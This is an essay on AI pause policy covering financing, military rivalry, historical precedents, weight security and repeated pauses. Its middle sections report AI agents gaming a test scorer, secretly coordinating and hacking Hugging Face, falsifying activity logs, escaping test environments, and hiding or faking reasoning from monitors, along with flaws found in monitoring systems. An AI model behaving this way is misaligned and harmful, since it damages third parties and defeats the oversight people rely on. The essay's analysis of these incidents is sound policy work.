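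When a company borrows heavily, losses that its shareholders can't absorb can spread through its lenders. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will more than double their AI-related bond sales this year, to over $305 billion, or about 8 percent of all bonds that financially solid companies sell. With chipmakers and data centre operators included, the AI industry is borrowing more than the British government. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a broader estimate of just over $4 trillion, which also counts the cloud companies' leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

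The companies would owe most of this money even if no one trained another frontier model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the developer gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment. The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

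The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) estimated that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it coming from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt. The Bank now expects the industry's financing needs to grow again in 2027. A pause in 2028 would therefore probably threaten more lenders than a pause now, unless investors lose confidence in AI first. The Bank doesn't discuss a pause, but a finance minister who believed that stopping AI could set off a banking crisis would have a reason to oppose one, even if AI companies had no influence.

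AI companies' share prices might collapse for reasons unrelated to safety, because the Bank reports repeated swings in what investors expect these companies to earn. A collapse would leave less money to lose from a pause and less money for frontier training, but it could also make governments desperate to rescue the industry.

Governments also like the growth that building data centres brings. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios attributed the upward revision of that figure to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. AI's share of the growth is difficult to measure, partly because companies import many of the chips, and imports don't add to American output.

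An economy can quickly come to rely on growth from AI spending. Suppose spending on AI infrastructure equals 2 percent of the economy and rises by half in a year. That increase adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the next year, and if it falls back to the old level, it subtracts about a point. A pause would therefore slow growth even if it only kept companies from increasing their spending, and voters might blame the pause for the slowdown.

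### Staying ahead of rival countries

The US military is reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the armed services will also create its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

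On 30 November, the leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project set a schedule for creating the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon would discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but if it doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

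The command is weak evidence that the military depends on frontier AI, because its purpose is to build large numbers of cheap drones and robots, which would keep working if frontier training stopped. But the armed services will also create career paths in robotics, and a four-star headquarters will have contractors and a budget to defend. By late 2027, many more officers will have a professional interest in military AI, and they would probably ask for an exemption from any pause.

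The stronger military argument is about the American lead over China. The US would lose that lead by stopping alone, and even a halt in every country would become harder to agree on later, because the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. Gan's model of takeoff shows by how much. The calculation here is original and assumes that a rival follows the leader's path six months behind:

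| Months after the leader's Automated Coder | Gap between leader and rival, as a share of Gan's capability scale |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10% |
| 13 | 23% |
| 18 | 71% |

If both countries stopped in month 6, the rival would have to accept a small permanent disadvantage. If they stopped in month 18, the rival would have to accept being far weaker than the leader for as long as the pause lasted, and the leader would give up the chance to become even stronger. Both would find the earlier deal easier to accept, although the rival might become more eager for a deal if it could see that it was about to lose badly.

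Countries have halted an arms race on unequal terms before. In 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty and agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, while keeping most of their existing ones. The treaty limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that the US and Britain each had. The limits lasted until 1936, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan eventually withdrew. The treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead.

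Governments agreed to stop building more battleships, then their most important weapon, while keeping the ones they had. This is encouraging for a pause that leaves existing AI models in use. But an AI pause would be harder to verify and quicker to break, because battleships were easy to count and took years to build.

### Why technologies become hard to control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British commission on cars worried mostly about the dust they threw up from unpaved roads, and by the time people understood the real problems, whole cities depended on cars.

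Advocates of an early pause could cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to act before the harm is clear, while advocates of a late pause could cite it as a reason to distrust predictions about what needs fixing. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would still be easy to change after mistakes came to light, rather than relying on better forecasting. For AI, that means building the ability to stop even if no one is sure yet that it will be needed, which both camps could support.

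Technologies can become entrenched through what economists call lock-in. In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, W. Brian Arthur imagined people choosing between two products, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If you prefer product B by 10 points, but each existing user adds 0.1 points to a product's value, you and everyone with your tastes will choose product A once it is more than 100 users ahead. Its lead then grows with every new customer, even if B would have been better for everyone.

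Businesses could become locked in to using AI as they train their staff and build their software around it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they will need next year's models. A firm that has built its software around one model might even welcome a year without having to adapt to a new one. Lock-in is therefore a much better argument against withdrawing models than against halting frontier training.

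The pressure against halting training is more likely to come from the companies that build and finance data centres. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. A few companies could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in a pause, whereas the benefit of a slightly safer future is spread over everyone. The companies could therefore block a pause even if most voters wanted one.

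Jan Kulveit, who criticized Bostrom's paper, described a worse possibility with Raymond Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and both suffer if people refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and most taxes come from its owners' profits, institutions can ignore what people want without suffering for it. People could gradually lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

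Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and his colleagues also expect people's losses of influence to reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to push for laws that make it easier to replace more workers.

If they are right, a later pause is harder to win because the public has less power to demand it. A strike against AI would achieve little at a company that no longer needed its staff. One reply is that people would still own shares and vote, and AI systems that faithfully served their users could help them defend their interests. But shareholders might not want a pause, and elections restrain a government less when its army doesn't need soldiers who might refuse orders.

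In the surveys from early 2026, hardly any firms had changed their headcount because of AI, so most workers had lost little bargaining power. This theory matters little for deciding whether to pause now or at the Automated Coder milestone in 2027. It matters more for a pause late in takeoff, when AI may be able to replace people in most kinds of work.

### Why the will to stop could grow

Stopping could become more expensive and still become more likely, if people become more willing to bear the expense. The Bank of England's report gives some reason to expect this, because it describes growing risks from AI itself as well as the risk of a collapse in AI investment. Besides warning about AI debt, the Bank cites recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control AI agents, and it considers cyber attacks a more prominent threat to financial stability than it did in July.

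Job losses could further strengthen the will to stop. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. If the executives are right, many workers will be unpleasantly surprised. A cut of 0.7 percent is too small to start a mass movement, but the executives gave that answer before the recent acceleration. Even after much larger losses, workers might demand compensation or limits on replacing staff instead of a halt to training.

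Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations shows how quickly a government can act against a technology that its economy relies on. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010, and that autumn the government extended the reactors' lives. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down, and by the summer parliament had voted to close them all. This went further than a pause on AI training would, because it shut down plants that were already running. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, could get electricity from other sources, and didn't have to worry that a rival would gain a military advantage from the closures.

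### Selling today's models during a pause

A well-designed pause could also cost AI companies less than they fear. The AI Futures Project proposes reserving most or all computing power for customers, which would let the companies keep earning money during the pause.

Gan assumes that a lab developing AI at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers. If a rule raised that share to 100 percent, the lab could serve about 2.2 times as much, and its revenue would rise unless prices fell by more than 55 percent. If the share rose only to 70 percent, the group's milder figure, revenue would rise unless prices fell by more than 36 percent. The lab would also save the cost of training, and its data centres would stay busy, which would help it repay its debts.

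But prices could easily fall that far. If no company could release a better model, customers would have less reason to pay extra for any of today's. In a pause that covered only American companies, Chinese developers would catch up within about a year, and many of them give their models away. The rule would probably protect companies' current income better than their share prices, which depend on growth. Some AI companies might support a common pause that spared them the expense of racing, but chipmakers would have less reason to, since part of their growth comes from that race.

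### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most encouraging precedent for stopping something that industry depends on. Manufacturers used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

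Few substitutes for CFCs were on sale for the main uses in 1987, though the treaty's success is sometimes credited to their existence. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. Once limits looked certain, producers had a reason to develop substitutes, and those with the best research could expect to profit from the change. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the rules, and rich countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. Treaty members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

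The Montreal Protocol is good evidence against the claim that stopping only gets harder. CFCs were more entrenched in 1987 than in 1974, but by 1987 governments had much better evidence of harm and companies could make money by complying. The treaty also supports starting with a modest limit on AI and tightening it later.

How far the comparison with CFCs applies to AI depends on what counts as a substitute. A business that wants help with its accounts may find today's model an adequate substitute for next year's, but an investor who paid for superintelligence or a general who wants a better model than China's would not. In a 2007 article comparing the Montreal Protocol on CFCs with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that the US expected to benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because doing so would prevent so many skin cancers.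 By contrast, he noted, it expected cutting greenhouse gases to cost far more than it gained. An AI pause by one country would probably be less like the CFC case, since much of the risk would remain if other countries continued.

### Evidence that would show which force is stronger

A government can stop AI development when it is willing to pay more than stopping would cost. The financial cost has been growing fairly steadily, while willingness to pay it tends to jump after an accident and may then fade. A pause could therefore become harder in most months and still be easier in the weeks after a disaster. Someone who wants a late pause would have to expect such an opportunity to come in time and have a plan ready for it.

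Polls could show how quickly support for a halt grows, but only if the questions mention the downsides, because many people will agree that AI should slow down if asked in general terms. Pollsters should ask the same people every few months whether they would still support a halt if it reduced their retirement savings by 5 percent, or if China might overtake the US. They should also ask whether the issue would change how respondents vote, because politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect votes.

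The most useful study would compare people whose workplaces adopt AI with similar people whose workplaces don't. If the first group turns against a pause as they come to rely on AI, that would support the claim that stopping gets harder. If they become more willing to stop, perhaps because they fear for their jobs, the claim would look much weaker. Polls just before and after an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents would show how much support for a pause rises and how long the increase lasts.

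The Census survey could supply data on AI adoption, but its questions keep changing. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier results aren't comparable with later ones. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", because an executive order required the new name. Willison hopes the change won't confuse respondents, and the survey does explain that the term used to be artificial intelligence.

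Historians could also test whether dependence makes a technology harder to stop by collecting cases in which governments tried to restrict one after learning that it was harmful. For each case they would record how much the economy relied on the technology, how visible the harm was, whether substitutes existed, whether rivals would have gained, and how long the restriction took. They would have to include failed attempts, since successful bans alone would make stopping look easy. Leaded petrol would be one case. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but the US began phasing it out only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

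There are too few good cases for a precise answer, but they could show which conditions matter most. If governments usually acted soon after the harm became visible, even when their economies relied heavily on the technology, waiting for clearer evidence about AI would be less risky. If they acted quickly only when substitutes were available and no rival stood to gain, pausing during a race with China would be much harder, even after a serious accident.

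## The risk of keeping dangerous models during a late pause

If a government halted AI development after an accident, the models that caused the accident would still exist. Their developers would have to protect the weights, control access, and monitor the models' behavior throughout the pause. Mistakes matter less in an early pause because the models are weaker, but a single failure in a late pause could be catastrophic. In Gan's example, the danger of waiting starts to outweigh the benefit of research at around month 16.

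### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are stored as a file, and a trillion weights at one byte each would fit on an ordinary portable drive. A thief who copies the file gets the result of a very expensive training run, and the developer can't switch the copy off. The thief could also run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Governments are probably the most capable thieves of model weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for weights, the highest of which should withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. They expected developers to need years and government help to reach that level. The AI Futures Project doubts that American companies have reached it yet.

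An insider can do as much damage as an outside attacker. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, whereas a state that obtained a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

A pause makes stealing a model more rewarding. While companies are racing, a stolen model falls behind the newest ones within months, but during a pause it stays level with the best, and thieves have longer to try. Developers also have longer to improve their defences, which was one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay. But a twelve-month pause would be too short to reach the highest level of security if that takes years.

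### Improving a stolen model

Holden Karnofsky also pointed out in 2023 that people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model without training a new one from scratch, such as better fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples), new tools, or prompts that lead the model to reason step by step. A model that seems safe enough when someone steals it could therefore become dangerous later. Karnofsky thought this made it risky to train models even slightly larger than the best ones of 2023.

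Something like this happened that year with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Meta shared the weights with approved researchers in February, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. In March, a Stanford team turned the smallest LLaMA model into a usable chatbot for less than $600. The team had obtained the weights legitimately, but anyone with the leaked copy could have built the same kind of chatbot.

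The Stanford team only made a weak model easier to use. More computing power can bring much larger gains, as it did when OpenAI trained o3 to reason. A state could afford that kind of training, and inspectors looking for giant pretraining runs might not notice it.

A developer that stops just short of a dangerous level of capability has a smaller safety margin than its tests suggest, because the margin must also cover any improvements a thief could make to a stolen copy of the model before the pause ends.

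### The attack on Hugging Face

A model can also do harm while its developer still has it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

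Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how that program worked. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment but continued, while others refused to take part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't improve their scores, because the program didn't make the check that worried them.

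The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A pause that only kept companies from releasing new models would have left it running.

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. It later found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If so, a careful company could keep such a model much more safely than OpenAI did. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight, and a monitor that catches one kind of attack may miss others.

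OpenAI was also slow to act on warning signs. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came eight days later, on 19 July. If a company kept a more dangerous model through a year-long pause, the model might do serious harm in less time than that.

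The attack was also hard to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many millions of words long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was small. OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed to leave out some important questions, such as whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

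### Misbehaviour at other companies

Other companies have this problem too. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping from test environments.

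Some of the danger predates these incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that AI agents working inside the leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system as of July found several new vulnerabilities. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

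More recent models may be harder to control. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

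These sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't give figures for how often the tests failed. But their account fits what OpenAI has published about July, and neither company denied it in its statement to Axios. An advocate of a late pause has to assume that companies can safely keep models stronger than these for months or years.

### Pressure to release or resume

A company that holds back a valuable model gives up revenue every month. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Less than four weeks later, it said it would soon release Astra broadly, while at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI may have had good safety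 reasons for the change, since it had spent those weeks strengthening its safeguards, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how much the coming share sale influenced the decision.

Developers can also weaken their promises to stop before they have to keep them. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if they outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

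During a late pause, a government that had ordered companies to stop training might still ask for their strongest model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how, early this year, Anthropic turned down the Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

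Competition makes this risk worse. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Some employees in Mills's report fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

One defence is to decide in advance what a company must show before it restarts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The documents would also have to cover continued use of the current model, which needs no new training run.

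### What a developer can do with the model

A developer that has paused training can do several things with its newest model, and the safer ones tend to lose more research.

| What the developer does | Danger that remains | Safety research lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling the model | Misuse, misbehaviour at many customers, more places to steal it from | Very little |
| Uses it only inside the company | Misbehaviour inside the lab, theft, a private advantage over everyone else | Outsiders' findings and evidence from wide use |
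| Allows only supervised safety research | Escape during experiments, theft | Work that people can't supervise closely |
| Goes back to an older model | The older model's own dangers, theft of the newer one from storage | Study of the newest failures, help from the newest model |
| Stores the weights | Theft, a later decision to restart the model | Everything that requires running the model |
| Deletes the weights | Someone trains a similar model | The same, probably for good |

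Selling the model brings in money, exposes it to far more situations than its developer could test, and lets outside researchers study it. But customers give agents access to their email, code and bank accounts, and the developer can't watch every agent closely. Under OpenAI's plan for Astra, most customers would get the model without its strongest hacking abilities.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model may get more access to sensitive systems than any customer would give it. In August, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said.

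Internal use would also make a pause harder to enforce, because engineers could use the model to prepare for the next training run while appearing to do other work. A company with a far stronger model than anyone else would also gain the dangerous amount of power that the Institute for Progress worries about.

Still, careful internal use can teach researchers things that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design better tests.

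A stricter approach is to allow only safety research, under close supervision. OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved safety work into more secure environments before other work. If the monitors flag a serious problem, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, which seems worthwhile if it prevents another attack.

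This would preserve much of the research that people want a late pause for, but that research is risky because learning the worst a model might do sometimes requires giving it the chance to do part of it. The attack on Hugging Face began during a safety test for which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full hacking ability.

Returning to an older model reduces the danger from everyday use, but it would have helped only partly in July. One search for agents that had used the main message board found 1,074 records from OpenAI's prototype and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model. OpenAI didn't publish how many agents of each kind it had started, so it is unclear which model was more likely to join in. A company might have to go back several generations to find a model it trusted, and its safety researchers would lose their best AI assistant and the chance to study the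 newest failures.

Storing the weights removes the danger of misbehaviour as long as nobody restarts the model. OpenAI (2026) did this with its prototype, which it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. Wijk and colleagues could still read what the agents had written, but they couldn't run the model again to test their explanations, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. It might be better to split the encryption key between the company, a regulator and an outside evaluator, so that they could restart the model only together, for an agreed experiment.

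Deleting the weights ends the risk that someone will steal them, but the developer still has the code, the data and the experience to train a similar model. Other countries would also have trouble checking that no copy remained.

Governments have faced a similar choice with smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or gave up their samples until only two official stocks remained, in the US and Russia. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying these, partly because scientists still want them for vaccine and treatment research. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health. Dangerous models might also be kept longer than planned, and forgotten copies seem at least as likely, since copying a file is easier than growing a virus.

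The company would probably do best to use an older model for customers and everyday work, keep the newest one encrypted, and restart it only for experiments that need it. But the newest model would then do very little of the safety research. People who want a late pause because stronger models make better assistants would lose much of the benefit they expected.

### Whether holding is safer than advancing

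Supporters of a late pause can reply that keeping a dangerous model is still safer than building a more dangerous one. This is true at any given moment in Gan's model, because stopping removes the step hazard of each advance.

But if the lab resumes later, it still goes through the rest of takeoff, so the time it spends holding the model comes on top. Whether that's worthwhile depends on what it learns and which model it keeps running. The figures below are an original calculation from Gan's numbers. They start at about month 16, assume that nothing has gone wrong before then, and cover the risk up to the end of takeoff:

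| What the lab does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 60% |
| Waits a year with its newest model, learns nothing, then continues | 85% |
| Waits a year with its newest model and moves its research computing power to safety, then continues | 38% |
| Does the same, but uses the model it had a month earlier while it waits | 27% |
| Does the same, but uses the model it had at the Automated Coder while it waits | 10% |

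In the last two rows, the lab stores its newest model until the year is over. The calculation assumes that nobody steals the stored model and that researchers learn as much from an older model as from the newest one. Advocates of a late pause would dispute the second assumption, and if they are right, going back to an older model helps less. But the lab gains so much in the last row that it could learn noticeably more slowly and still do better than by keeping the newest model running.

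Keeping dangerous models during a pause can be riskier than continuing development if safety research achieves very little in that time. A pause whose rules reserve all computing power for customers comes closest to this case, since companies would keep their newest models without studying them. Safety research could also achieve little if it were slowed by the need for human review, or if a company locked up its model and had no weaker one worth studying.

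Theft can also reverse the comparison. If a state steals the model and keeps improving it, the developer faces a growing danger with a model that is no longer improving. OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, including defending against other AI systems, so a developer that stops improving its models might also stop improving its defences. The developer could exempt purely defensive work from the pause, but models that are better at finding security flaws are also better at exploiting them.

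Pausing also stops being safer if the company that pauses is more careful than the rivals that continue. Its own models would be no more dangerous than before, but a less careful company would build the next ones. Any pause that doesn't cover every company carries this risk, which grows as the leaders' advantage shrinks.

These conditions mean that a late pause needs to start with working security, productive safety research and a plan for the current model, but they don't make advancing safe.

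### Whether an earlier pause avoids the problem

An early pause begins with weaker models, which are safer to hold and less useful to a thief. If the pause lasts until researchers know how to build safe systems, nobody has to hold a dangerous model in the meantime. If it lasts only six months or a year, companies end up with the same dangerous models after development resumes.

Postponing the problem can still help. Developers could use the time to improve their security, test their monitoring and practise restarting stored models safely, all with models that would cause less damage if something went wrong. But if they spent the time only on alignment research, their weights might still be easy to steal when they built the dangerous models.

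Even an early pause can't recall models whose weights anyone can download. Karnofsky's worry about stolen models applies to these too, since people could keep improving them during the pause. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If open models keep improving, guarding the weights of today's best models will matter less, because a thief could download an equally capable one. An early pause avoids this only if it also covers the developers of open models, many of whom are in China.

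Even if a pause began now, existing models would not all be harmless. OpenAI put its prototype into storage in July, and if Mills's sources are right, both OpenAI and Anthropic now have models that many of their employees don't believe are safe to release. The companies would have to decide what to do with those models as soon as the pause began.

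## Whether a pause can be repeated, and what builds up while it lasts

A pause that began now and ended after a year would only postpone the more dangerous models, so its value depends partly on whether the world could pause again when they arrived. By then the public might be less willing to pause, and the leading country might no longer be far enough ahead to do so without falling behind. Computing power and better algorithms would also build up during the pause, which could make development faster once it resumed and an international agreement harder to keep.

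### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Grace expects a first pause to create support and working institutions, while the people she is answering treat political support as something governments can use only once. Scientists and governments have paused research before, sometimes more than once.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. Seven months later about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years because the feared accidents never happened.

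In hindsight this was close to a false alarm, yet it didn't discredit the people who raised it. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined a call to hold off on heritable gene editing in people. That call was less successful, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited.

The 1974 case fits AI poorly in other ways. The field was small and run by the people who wanted the pause, and almost no companies had money at stake. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was secretly setting up a programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons at about the same time.

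Gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, has stopped and restarted several times. Flu researchers paused some of it for about a year in 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on flu, SARS and MERS. It ended that pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky projects, but the panel reviewed only a handful. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

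So a government can pause again even if the earlier pause settled very little. But the 2025 order probably came more from suspicion that laboratory research had caused Covid than from experience gained in 2014. These pauses also affected few laboratories and no large investors, and the American ones didn't bind other countries.

Nuclear testing is a closer match because it involved rival powers. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union restarted and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. The collapse of the pause didn't prevent a more durable agreement, although the Cuban missile crisis in between also frightened both sides. American officials learned from the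 collapse and promised to stay ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union cheated again.

Grace's readers argued mostly about Covid. One doubted that countries are as ready for a pandemic now as they were in 2020, because the measures became controversial and their opponents have had years to organise. This reader thought that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people agree, at the time and afterwards, that it worked, was fair and was worth doing. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research. A third expected a quicker response to a visibly deadlier virus, and thought that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute vaccines, would be a good model.

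Past epidemics support both sides. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 US states that had permanently weakened public health powers by September 2021. South Korea, by contrast, fixed the obvious failures that a MERS outbreak exposed in 2015. It changed its laws, and in 2020 it approved a commercial Covid test about two weeks after its first case.

An AI pause would not disrupt daily routines, so a backlash on the scale of the one against Covid restrictions is less likely. But voters would notice if it caused a stock market fall and a recession. Davidson's fear that the public would refuse a second pause after seeing no result from the first seems most justified in that case. A first pause would be much easier to repeat if it did little economic damage, had a clear end and produced visible results.

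One such product could be a way of checking what companies do with their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their computers run, sort the jobs into categories such as research and customer service, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. They expect later rules to be quicker to write if companies have already tested this system. Lifland similarly argues that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gains little time but gives the company practice.

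The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. After Fukushima, Germany began with a three-month moratorium, and its oldest reactors never restarted. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this risk low for AI. She thinks people are unlikely to forget a technology if it is really so valuable, and future societies will be as able as ours to decide to restart it.

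### How long one country can stop

A lead over rivals shrinks while the leader pauses. The AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, thinks the US could halt for about a year before China caught up. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said the top Chinese models were behind by "several months or more".

Catching up takes longer than the lead itself because much of China's progress comes from published American ideas and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn as the gap closes, so the rival has to cover the last part with its own slower research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this into a formula, where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the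 halt:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 percent of the rival's progress. If catching up still takes twelve months, copying would have to supply 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share, so the twelve-month estimate rests on judgment.

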